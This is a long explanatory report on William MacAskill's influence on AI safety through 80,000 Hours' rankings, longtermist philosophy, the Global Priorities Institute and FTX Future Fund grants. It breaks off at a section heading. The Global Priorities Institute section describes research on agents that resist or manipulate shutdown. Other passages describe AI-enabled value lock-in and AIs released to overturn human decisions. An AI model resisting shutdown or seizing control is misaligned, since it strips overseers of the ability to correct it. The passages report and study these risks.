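# William MacAskill's influence on AI safety careers, research and funding

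## From charity to AI risk: 80,000 Hours and AI safety careers, 2009–2026

William MacAskill, born in Glasgow in 1987, is a Scottish moral philosopher who helped start effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reason to find the ways to help others most. He studied at Cambridge and Oxford and wrote his doctoral thesis on how to act when unsure which moral view is right. His books for general readers are *Doing Good Better* (2015), about giving and careers, and *What We Owe the Future* (2022), about our obligations to future generations.

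In 2009 MacAskill and Toby Ord, a fellow graduate student at Oxford, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. In October 2011 he and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which gives free career advice and is named after the number of hours in a typical working life. He also co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, an umbrella body for both, in 2011 or 2012 (accounts differ). According to *William MacAskill*, a profile in The Org's directory, he later helped establish the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of AI.

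The early work was on global poverty. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd traces 80,000 Hours to data Ord showed him on how much ill health different treatments prevent per dollar. The best treatments prevented about ten times as much as the average one.

The argument about AI came from people other than MacAskill. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for the online forum LessWrong, had long argued that machines more capable than humans could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours later recalled that its staff were sceptical when they met these ideas in 2009. LessWrong also introduced more people to effective altruism than anything MacAskill had built. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 39.1% had first heard of the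 movement there, compared with 3 to 5% through 80,000 Hours.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks problems

80,000 Hours wants to know where one more person would do the most good. Nobody can measure that directly, so in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* the staff split it into three ratios that multiply back together:

> good done per extra person = scale × tractability × neglectedness

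MacAskill did not devise this scheme. 80,000 Hours credits it to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), and developed it further with staff at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Problems differ by factors of thousands, so 80,000 Hours scores each ratio on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding the scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

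Wiblin's profile of AI risk, from about 2017, gave a full set of scores.

| Factor | Ratio | AI's score | What the score stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | good done ÷ share of the problem solved | 15 of 16 | Solving the problem would cut the risk of extinction by about 3 percentage points |
| Tractability | share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources | 4 of 8 | Doubling the effort would remove about 1% of the risk |
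| Neglectedness | proportional increase in resources ÷ extra person | 8 of 12 | About $10 million a year, or 100 full-time staff |

The scale score reflects an estimate that the chance of a serious AI catastrophe within a century lay between 1% and 10%; 3% is roughly the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the effort, which meant adding about 100 people, would remove a hundredth of that risk, or 0.03 percentage points. Each newcomer would therefore cut the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points, or one chance in 300,000. Multiplied by eight billion lives, that gives an expected 25,000 or so lives saved per person who joins, not counting future generations.

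Every number in that calculation is a guess, and tractability is the least certain. If Wiblin had assumed that doubling the effort would remove 0.1% of the risk, the result would have been a tenth as large. 80,000 Hours warns readers not to rely on the absolute figures and recommends using the scores only to compare problems.

Even the comparisons between causes depend mostly on scale. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, a forum user called OmariZi asked why AI ranked so far above factory farming when the summaries of the two looked alike. Someone called Ben, replying for the organisation, said that the two scored about the same on neglectedness and tractability, but that AI's scale was 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly because of existential risk. He added that the ranking was partly an overall judgement call. A reader who doubts the existential risk therefore has little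 reason to rank AI first using this method.

In his 2022 profile for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within a century at around 10% and the number of people working directly on the problem at about 300, with a 90% range from 100 to 1,500. If tractability stays at 1%, the estimated value of one more person is almost exactly the same as in 2017, because the estimated risk and the workforce had both tripled.

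### Who put AI first

AI reached the top of 80,000 Hours' ranking of focus areas in 2016. *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, a summary of that ranking, lists AI as the highest of ten areas and more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, which came last. The organisation had grown out of global health data, so its priorities had reversed in about five years.

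Todd describes the decision as collective, writing that "we decided" in the year that a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected. He credits researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute with first showing the staff what concern for future generations implied. He mentions MacAskill there as the cofounder who later helped coin the word "longtermism" for the view. For his profile, Wiblin drew on interviews with people including Bostrom, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Jan Leike, then a researcher at DeepMind.

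MacAskill's website lists him as cofounder and president of 80,000 Hours. But Todd "grew" it from a student society, according to Penguin Random House's *Benjamin Todd*, and the staff, not the president, seem to have done the ranking. A passage quoted in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* describes the later procedure, in which a designated person gathers views from inside and outside the organisation, then settles its position. MacAskill's part in the 2016 choice looks indirect. He helped create an organisation whose members were willing to change their views about causes, and other people supplied the argument that persuaded them.

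### Did the advice move careers?

The best individual example is Neel Nanda. According to Todd, Nanda was a mathematics undergraduate heading for finance or a master's degree, and had heard of AI safety (technical, policy and strategic work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI) but saw no place for himself in it. 80,000 Hours introduced him to researchers, and he went on to do internships. He joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and now leads its mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Todd says many others whom the organisation advised before 2020 now lead teams too, but he gives no count.

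A 2020 Open Philanthropy survey provides more systematic evidence. It covered people doing, or considering, work aimed at the long-term future, which includes AI safety. Open Philanthropy's advisers suggested people who had come to their attention since 2017. The survey asked respondents how they first learned about EA or related ideas, and a staff member sorted the 217 free-text answers by source. Personal contact was the most common source and played some part in 36% of cases. No individual, MacAskill included, had introduced more than two respondents. MacAskill's work had its own category, in which *Doing Good Better* accounted for about twice as many first encounters as his podcast interviews, though the numbers were too small to be reliable. The 80,000 Hours website also had a category, and four people had found the site by searching the web for something like impactful careers.

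The median respondent first encountered these ideas in 2015, the year before AI topped the list, which complicates any claim that the AI ranking drew people in. The ranking may well have redirected such people after they joined the movement, but a question about first contact cannot show that.

In the 2024 EA Survey, 15.8% of respondents said they first heard of effective altruism (EA) through 80,000 Hours, second only to personal contacts at 17.9%. Among the most recent arrivals, the figure was 24.6%. When respondents could select multiple factors that had been important in getting them involved, 59.2% picked 80,000 Hours, up from about 20% a decade earlier. Some of this comes from how the survey found its sample, since 18.5% of respondents had reached it through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the share who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours falls to 11.5%, and the share who called it important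 to their involvement falls to 53.2%. Of the 111 people who first heard of EA from a book they could name, 29.7% named MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. These figures measure entry into effective altruism, and many effective altruists never work on AI.

The organisation's own figures mostly measure reach. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) described itself as still a top entry point into the EA community. According to its summary of that review, staff numbers grew by 53% between 2022 and 2024, while the hours people spent with its content grew by 30%. A reader calculated from the full review that spending per hour of attention had risen from $14.90 to $18.00. Video then more than doubled the hours in 2025. By May 2026 the organisation had 50 staff, according to Arden Koehler's *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* (2026), and Todd's publisher says 80,000 Hours advises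 over 1,000 people a year. Hours of video watched don't show how many people changed careers, and the summary gives no count of those who did.

Self-reports cannot establish the counterfactual impact of 80,000 Hours, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nanda had heard of AI safety before the introductions, and without them he might have entered the field a year later, or through a friend, or never. He also cannot know who would otherwise have had his job. 80,000 Hours emphasized this last problem in its early years, calling it replaceability: if one person turns down a job, someone else usually takes it. The surveys also reach only people who stayed in touch with the movement or whom a funder's advisers had noticed, so they miss anyone who took the advice and dropped out.

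The field's growth doesn't settle how much influence 80,000 Hours had either. Wiblin counted fewer than 100 people working on AI safety in about 2017. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* now puts the number working on AI alignment and control alone at around 1,000. Over the same years AI went from playing Go to writing software, which would have drawn people in whatever 80,000 Hours advised. Still, the field was tiny for most of this period. When it had 300 people, an organisation that had caused even 30 of them to join would have shaped it considerably. Thirty seems plausible, given that more than half of effective altruists credit 80,000 Hours for their involvement, but this is a guess, and no study has measured it.

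### The 2025 turn to AGI

80,000 Hours went from ranking AI first to working on little else in spring 2025. Niel Bowerman, who was not one of its founders, had been chief executive since January 2024. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* committed the staff to helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. They thought AGI was plausible by 2030 and that people could still influence laws and norms, and they admitted that they lacked the capacity to cover AI well alongside everything else. Existing articles on other causes would stay online, but new ones would have to meet a much higher standard. The job board would still list posts outside AI, but more selectively.

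The most developed objection came from a commenter named Rocky under the 80,000 Hours announcement on the EA Forum. Rocky found the new direction valuable but wanted it under a different name. Rocky argued that thirteen years of public trust and search-engine standing had made 80,000 Hours the place where people with no fixed cause could find one, that no newer project could soon replace it, and that fewer people would now find their way to animal welfare or global health. Rocky also argued that if AGI is five years off, the world needs its nuclear and biosecurity specialists doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecasts.

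A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still build one. The harder problem was that the existing site did not convey how urgent the organisation thought AI had become, and it wanted to be honest with readers about that. Nuclear and biological risks remained in scope where they affected how the AI transition went. The staff member conceded that the narrower focus might lose the organisation its traditional audience, and that this could even reduce its impact on AI.

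The two sides partly meant different things by neutrality. 80,000 Hours calls itself cause-neutral, meaning it would follow the evidence to whichever cause proved most important. Rocky was defending a service that is useful to people who have reached different conclusions. 80,000 Hours kept the first kind of neutrality but gave up the second. In its announcement, it acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected and named Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good as alternatives.

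Its answer on reversing course is weaker. The staff set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing direction and planned to identify warning signs, but named none. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) repeated that its work would change if AI stopped being the most pressing problem, again without giving a test for this. The policy has already had one small trial. Early in 2026 the staff replaced "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade" in the announcement, because they now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. They kept the strategy the same, which is defensible because a few years' delay hardly removes the risk, but it is still unclear what evidence would be enough to change it.

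The problem list changed along with the strategy. In 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), the staff merged separate categories into one ranking, added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and took off "meta" problems such as building effective altruism and global priorities research. As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* shows these core problems, in order:

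1. Loss of control of AI
2. Extreme power concentration
3. Engineered pandemics
4. Great power conflict
5. Factory farming
6. Global health
7. Climate change

A further group of "emerging priorities" includes the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment (people ceding control to AI step by step) and space governance. Todd calls the top three nearly tied. In the notes to the list, 80,000 Hours says its staff are "pretty sure" the exact order is wrong somewhere. The staff name Coefficient Giving and Forethought among their sources. MacAskill's current research feeds back into the ranking through Forethought.

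Those notes are also relevant to how much the AI priority still depends on longtermism. A reader who doesn't care about future generations or animals, but expects transformative AGI as soon as 2030, would plausibly still put AI and biological risks first because they endanger people alive now. Nanda, for example, was sceptical of longtermism but took up AI safety work anyway.

### Should safety-minded people work at AI companies?

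80,000 Hours has pointed people towards AI companies for about as long as it has recommended the field. In his profile, Wiblin told would-be technical researchers that most of the work happened in universities and at firms such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He presented Paul Christiano, whom OpenAI had hired after he wrote about AI safety independently, as an example to follow. OpenAI was then a project with $1 billion in pledged donations for developing AI safely. The advice was easier to give then than it is now, when Todd describes the best-resourced companies as being in a race that makes it extremely tempting to cut corners.

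One argument for taking a safety job at an AI company is that safety research protects people only if developers use it, and an employee is well placed to see that they do. Nanda's team at DeepMind has also trained many junior researchers. But a talented employee strengthens the whole company, and safety work that makes a model more dependable also makes it easier to sell, which may speed up the AI race. Both the harm and the benefit of taking the job are smaller if someone equally good would otherwise have filled it.

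In 2025 the staff of 80,000 Hours gave working at an AI company as an example of a role in which a person could do "a large amount of accidental harm". They did not advise against such work, but said people doing it should keep "steadfastly pointed at having a positive impact". Meeting that condition depends mostly on the employee's character, which is hard for an adviser to check and may change after several years of being paid by the company and working with its staff. In the announcement, the staff also promised to send more people towards the high-impact AI posts on their job board, and they ruled out no employer. They chose to judge their own work by how much it helps AI go better, rather than by how closely it relates to AI. Applied to vacancies, that test would separate a safety post from a sales post at the same firm, but it would not resolve an objection to the firm itself.

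The advice has affected the organisation's legal form. When 80,000 Hours left its parent body, Effective Ventures, in April 2025, it split into two entities, only one a registered charity. A staff member explained that the UK's charity regulator does not regard advising someone on a job at a for-profit company as clearly charitable.

Todd describes a range of opinion on how hard the safety problem is, and people's views of safety jobs at AI companies depend largely on where they fall in it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the only answer is to stop building generally capable AI, which makes a safety job at a company building it very hard to justify. Many people inside the companies expect to solve the problems in the ordinary course of development, in which case an extra safety researcher is useful but not vital. Todd says most of the AI safety community is betting that the problem is somewhere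 in between and can be solved with a great deal of research and care. The case for joining is strongest in that scenario, provided the research keeps pace with the systems it is meant to make safe.

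## Longtermism, value lock-in and the Global Priorities Institute, 2017–2025

80,000 Hours put AI first in 2016, a year before the moral view behind that choice had a name. People who held the view mostly said they were interested in reducing "x-risk", short for existential risk. MacAskill later wrote that he disliked the phrase because it was jargon and listeners took it to mean only extinction. Ord and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith started discussions about a better term, and MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017.

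MacAskill first defined longtermism as the view that the most important determinant of our actions' value is their effect on the very long-run future. In 2019 he renamed this view "strong longtermism" and used "longtermism" for a weaker claim, partly because he expected the weaker claim to win wide support and the stronger one to meet a lot of pushback. In 2021 he settled on defining longtermism as the view that influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism as the view that it is *the* key moral priority.

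*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by MacAskill and his Oxford colleague Hilary Greaves, credits Nick Bostrom and Nick Beckstead with earlier versions of longtermism. Bostrom argued in 2003 that anyone who wants the greatest total wellbeing should maximise the chance that humanity settles space, and Beckstead reached a similar view in 2013 from broader assumptions. MacAskill supplied the name, a popular book and, with Greaves, a more rigorous argument.

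### The argument, premise by premise

The basic case has three premises:

1. Future people matter morally as much as people alive today.
2. There may be a vast number of them.
3. People alive today can predictably make their lives go better or worse.

MacAskill interprets the first premise to mean that changing when people live, without changing anyone's wellbeing, makes the world neither better nor worse. This still lets parents favour their own children, but it rules out the common practice in economics of giving future welfare a little less weight each year simply because it comes later. At a rate of 1.5% a year, welfare more than a few centuries from now counts for almost nothing.

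For the second premise, the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper starts from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now. With ten billion lives per century, that chance alone gives an expected 100 trillion future people.

The third premise is the hardest to defend, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill accept this for many decisions, but they look for exceptions in "persistent states", conditions that the world might soon enter and then stay in for an extremely long time. Extinction is the obvious one. Another is a world under the permanent control of an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at nearly everything. If an action now changes which persistent state the world ends up in, its effects don't fade.

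Strong longtermism holds that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future can start as soon as a century from now. Greaves and MacAskill test the claim on a society choosing how to spend its money, and use AI safety as one of their examples.

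### What $100 spent on AI safety buys

The standard to beat is bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together these give a cut in risk of 0.001 percentage points per billion dollars. There are ten million lots of $100 in a billion dollars, so:

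> lives per $100 = expected future lives × 0.001 × 0.01 ÷ 10,000,000

They run the sum with three population estimates, and do the same for pandemics and asteroids.

| Expected future lives | Basis | AI safety | Pandemic prevention | Asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main) | Their minimum for a reasonable estimate | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
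| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | Ten billion lives per century, on Earth only, for a million years | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI safety beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000, but it also has the weakest data. The asteroid figures rest on sky surveys with known costs, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI. They deliberately set the AI risk at 0.1%, below the 1–10% that experts tended to give. The 1% reduction in that risk per billion dollars is their own estimate, though it is a hundred times less optimistic than Wiblin's 2017 scores, in which an extra $10 million a year removed the same share of the risk.

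The result hardly depends on astronomical future populations, although they get most of the attention. With the other two inputs fixed, AI safety matches bednets once 25 billion lives are at stake, which is the number of people who would live over two and a half centuries at the restricted rate. If only the eight billion people alive now are counted and the risk is raised to 1%, $100 still saves 0.08 lives, about three times what bednets achieve. The case for AI safety therefore depends mainly on how likely catastrophe is and whether money can prevent it. A reader who thinks a billion dollars would achieve almost nothing can reject the conclusion without estimating how many people will live in the far future.

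David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at the Global Priorities Institute, attacked the population figure from a different direction in *High Risk, Low Reward*. People who worry about existential risk tend to think it is high. But if it is high in every century, humanity won't last long, and there is much less future to save. Suppose each century is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r*. Surviving this century is then worth *v/r*, since *1/r* is the expected number of centuries, counting this one. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f × r*, so the gain is:

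> (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk cancels out of the calculation, so even eliminating all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, which is a lot but far from astronomical.

Ord puts existential risk this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed at that level every century, the expected future would be six centuries, or 60 billion lives, and Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate would fall from 100 lives per $100 to 0.06. That is still about twice as good as bednets, but a modest error in the 1% assumption would reverse the ranking. To keep the original estimate, a longtermist has to believe that risk is high now and will later fall to almost nothing. Some do, because they expect humanity to grow wiser or spread to other planets, but this is a substantial extra assumption.

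Other objections concern adding up claims across people. Karri Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge From Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, argues that the case for strong longtermism fails on moral views that limit how far many people's small claims can outweigh one person's large claim. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument still holds under several other moral theories, but they accept that it may depend on giving very small probabilities their full weight.

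Strong longtermism is also narrower in scope than its name suggests. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments establish less than the expansive view many people have in mind. In 2021 the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it. The argument shows that additional money was valuable when spending was that low, but Greaves and MacAskill say they are unsure whether strong longtermism would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on such work.

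### Doubts about the hinge of history

Meanwhile, MacAskill was making an argument that weighed against any spending on AI, at least for now. Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose work shaped the field, had written that "we live during the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) noted that many longtermists he knew would put the chance of this above 30%, which he thought was far too high.

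*Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill 2020) defines a time's influence as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if spent directly at that time. Money invested instead at a 5% real return grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and our successors will probably know more about how to use it. So a patient altruist should spend now only if present opportunities are exceptional.

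He gives two reasons for doubting that they are. One is a base rate. If 100 trillion people are still to come, a person picked at random has a one in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence with a Bayes factor, a measure of its strength, of about ten million. A well-run medical trial that just reaches statistical significance has a factor of about three, and the arguments about superintelligence are informal. He thinks a mistake in the reasoning is more likely than our living at the decisive moment.

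The other reason is that people's factual and moral beliefs have improved over time. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, and would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it. We should expect our descendants to see us in much the same way.

MacAskill took the opposing evidence seriously. The present is unusual because humanity still lives on one planet and the economy is growing at a rate it cannot sustain for thousands of years. He thought this showed that the most influential people might live within the next few thousand years, which is no reason to hurry. He argued that anyone who finds the hinge claim too hard to believe must also reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence.

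Andreas Mogensen, a colleague of MacAskill's at the institute, found a flaw in the base rate in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022). He pointed out that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity survives to fill the galaxy. Anyone who knew it was true would therefore have no reason to prevent extinction this century, which is the opposite of what Parfit meant. Without that assumption, most of the prior probability comes from the possibility that we are among the last people. If there is a 10% chance that the current generation is the last, the prior is about one in 77,000. Raising that to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 8,500, which is still a lot for informal arguments to provide but over a thousand times less than MacAskill demanded.

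Mogensen also thought MacAskill had blurred the line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, so his argument discouraged immediate spending on AI research but not movement-building. The argument had little visible effect on priorities at 80,000 Hours, which continued to rank AI first. MacAskill has since changed his mind and now thinks the world is entering one of its most critical periods. When he returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, one chapter of the episode was titled "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

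### Value lock-in

In the same chapter, MacAskill doubted what he called the "Value Lock-In view", which holds that some technology will let the people or machines that exist at the time preserve their values indefinitely and so control the rest of history. He attributed the best-known version, in which that technology is AI, to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Two years later, in *What We Owe the Future*, he treated lock-in as a danger in its own right, describing it as an event after which one set of values governs the world for a very long time, perhaps for ever.

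Ruling ideologies have so far always lost power eventually, because leaders die, their heirs disagree, subjects rebel or rivals invade. AGI could remove each of these threats. Software doesn't age and can be copied exactly, so an AI that held a regime's goals could pursue them indefinitely. In a scenario Greaves and MacAskill describe, an authoritarian country builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and an AI army then make rebellion and coups impossible. Before dying, the leader hands power to an AI successor programmed with the leader's goals or trained on the leader's words and behaviour.

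Value lock-in could be catastrophic even if humanity survives. The regime might settle other star systems, because most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and so rule over far more people than have ever lived. Their lives might go badly, and no one could correct the mistake. MacAskill thinks this could happen without a cruel dictator. Almost every past society accepted practices that we now find appalling, and ours probably makes serious moral errors too. If a well-meaning government had locked in the values of 1600, slavery might have lasted for ever.

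In the book, MacAskill assesses such changes by their significance (how much better or worse they make the world), their persistence, and their contingency (how far they depended on people's choices). His main example of contingency is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might not have happened without a particular moral campaign. The philosopher B.V.E. Hyde objects that longtermists exaggerate how much individuals can steer history, since economic and institutional forces often make an outcome hard to avoid. This objection is fair for some of the historical cases but weaker for lock-in by AI, where the worry is that one developer or government could gain the power to override those forces.

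This mattered for AI safety because it weakened the assumption that a system is safe if it does what its operators want. An operator who wanted to rule permanently could use an obedient superintelligence to do so.

Others also worked on value lock-in. Bostrom wrote in the 2000s about a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the top of the world order, and the economist Bryan Caplan wrote about the risk of totalitarian world government in 2008. Greaves and MacAskill relied on an unpublished manuscript by the physicist Jess Riedel for their claim that AI rule could last as long as civilisation. In 2022, the year MacAskill's book came out, Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman published *AGI and Lock-In*. It goes into much more technical detail than the book, including how digital error correction could stop stored values from drifting, and concludes that AI-run institutions could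 pursue almost any set of goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. The influence was mutual, since MacAskill names Shulman among the people to whom his hinge chapter owed most.

AI researchers now use the term, though often in another sense. In 2021 *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, co-written by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, warned of "value-lock", in which language models trained on old text entrench outdated social attitudes. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika listed value lock-in among eight hazards in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* in June 2022, two months before MacAskill's book came out, meaning small groups using AI to entrench oppressive systems. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues in 2025, concerns a feedback loop in which chatbots learn people's beliefs and repeat them back until opinion stagnates. MacAskill's book made the idea much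 better known, but the first two papers predate it, which suggests that the term would have reached AI research anyway.

### The Global Priorities Institute

Much of this philosophy came out of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that opened in 2018 to get academics working on how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy was among its main funders. MacAskill did research there, but Greaves was its founding director. By its own account, the institute ran 20 academic workshops, two series of memorial lectures, a summer fellowship and a training programme whose economists went on to universities such as MIT, Stanford and Chicago.

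The Global Priorities Institute took up AI late. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Eva Vivalt put research on uncertainty and more empirical economics first, and said of AI only that the staff were looking into whether there were useful ways to contribute. The institute's publication list has about 160 papers, of which around 35 come under headings about AI or digital minds. The earliest dated one is from 2022, and many are about whether AI systems could be conscious or how people would treat them if they were. Thirteen come under the philosophers' heading for risks from AI. None of MacAskill's papers is in the AI categories.

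Elliott Thornley did the most practical of the AI work, on the shutdown problem of how to build a capable agent that won't resist when people try to turn it off. Thornley proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to make people press the off-switch or stop them from pressing it, even when this sets back the agents' other goals. The proposed solution is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, while still preferring better results among runs of the same length. Such an agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to delay its shutdown. Thornley and several co-authors tried this on simple agents moving around a grid, cutting the reward for any run length that an agent had already chosen often. The agents learned to choose lengths more or less at random and still did well at each length. It is much harder to tell whether the method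 works for frontier models.

The institute also published sceptics. Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* argued that self-improving AI would probably not bring runaway growth in intelligence, because good ideas get harder to find and a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. Thorstad wrote it before AI systems did much AI research themselves. To its credit, the institute employed two of the most effective critics of MacAskill's arguments, Thorstad and Mogensen.

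The institute closed at the end of July 2025. It contributed directly to AI safety through a small body of papers, most from its last three years. Its larger contribution was probably making longtermism a respectable subject for academic philosophers, which is hard to measure.

### Longtermism as an ideology

Critics outside the institute have focused more on the people who accept these calculations than on the calculations themselves. In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (Mathur 2026, *P(doom)*). They argue that these movements share members and assumptions, that their dream of a perfected posthuman future descends from twentieth-century eugenics, and that this dream drives the race to build AGI. On this account, AI safety is part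 of the same project as the race. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, warns readers that "AI safety" doesn't mean what they think, and by November was founding an institute to oppose TESCREAL ideas.

The movements do share people, and Bostrom influenced several of them. But an idea's origins don't show that it is false, and the acronym groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky, a leading rationalist, wants to halt the AI development that many singularity enthusiasts want to speed up. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, a post from December 2025, argues that outsiders confuse longtermism with transhumanism, and that its actual faults are being dull, overly philosophical and impractical. This criticism is a good challenge to claims about MacAskill's influence, since people were working on AI safety well before 2017. Research on AI-enabled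 seizures of power is perhaps the best candidate for a contribution from longtermist thinking.

In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026), who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the narrower accusation that utilitarians at AI companies threaten humanity because their theory could favour replacing people with vast numbers of blissful AIs. If the public voted to keep humans in control, a utilitarian might regard that as locking in the wrong values and release AIs able to overturn the decision. Hendrycks cites as evidence the many effective altruists in senior alignment jobs and an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they believe AIs would be morally superior. Hendrycks wants governments to block this influence and AIs to follow a morality that gives more weight to the people one is connected to.

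Effective altruists replied that their movement is almost obsessed with preventing extinction, and that a utilitarian who wants happy AIs still has to solve alignment, because a misaligned system would pursue some arbitrary goal instead. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people named would endorse extinction. Much of the case against them rests on their friendships, marriages and shared houses, which are weak evidence of what anyone would do with a superintelligence.

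The philosophical point is harder to dismiss. When Greaves and MacAskill count future "human" lives, they include non-biological descendants of comparable moral status, so a universe full of flourishing AIs and no biological humans could score very highly on their measure. Their proof covers only options that do no net harm in the near future, which would exclude a gamble with the lives of everyone now alive. But they adopt that limit to make the comparison work, and they call it innocuous. A strong longtermist who wants to treat it as a moral rule needs a separate justification.

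## Effective altruist money for AI safety, 2012–2026

Two fortunes have paid for most of effective altruism's work on AI safety. MacAskill helped bring in Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which funded grants for less than nine months before the business behind it collapsed in fraud. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have paid for far more of the work, and MacAskill's documented part in their funding is small.

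### Bankman-Fried and the FTX Future Fund

MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried in 2012 and became his moral adviser, according to Torres in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). MacAskill was then promoting "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. Torres is a hostile source, but Bankman-Fried also credited the movement and often told journalists that this idea was the only reason he went into finance, as Kahn reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022). Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his fortune at one point reached an estimated $22 billion. Many physics graduates go into trading anyway, so MacAskill may have changed what Bankman-Fried planned to do with the money more than how he made it.

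FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022, with MacAskill on the team. *Announcing the Future Fund* promised at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion, for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on safe AI. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, had come from Open Philanthropy.

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), which MacAskill co-wrote, reports that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. AI received $20 million (15%), less than effective altruism itself ($34 million) or work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million).

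The fund made 60 of its 76 AI grants through an experiment called regranting. It gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours after checking for harms and conflicts of interest. A $5 million grant to the non-profit Ought, for a research assistant built on a language model, made up nearly half of the regrantors' AI money. The fund also gave $1.5 million to Cornell University for Lionel Levine's group to work on alignment theory, and up to $490,000 for a summer programme teaching students about machine learning and AI safety. Nover reports in *Hard Numbers* that the Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from Bankman-Fried that year.

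ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reported that total commitments had reached $210 million by 1 September. About $160 million of that came from the fund's staff and $50 million from regrantors. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that about $32 million had gone to AI safety by August, again about 15%. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* gives a much larger figure, citing a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organisations. Most of that was a $500 million investment in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rather than a donation.

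Some of the largest grants went to organisations close to the fund's team. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill co-founded, received $13.9 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, received $15 million, and its website listed MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. Together these grants nearly equalled the fund's estimated spending on AI safety.

### What the collapse cost

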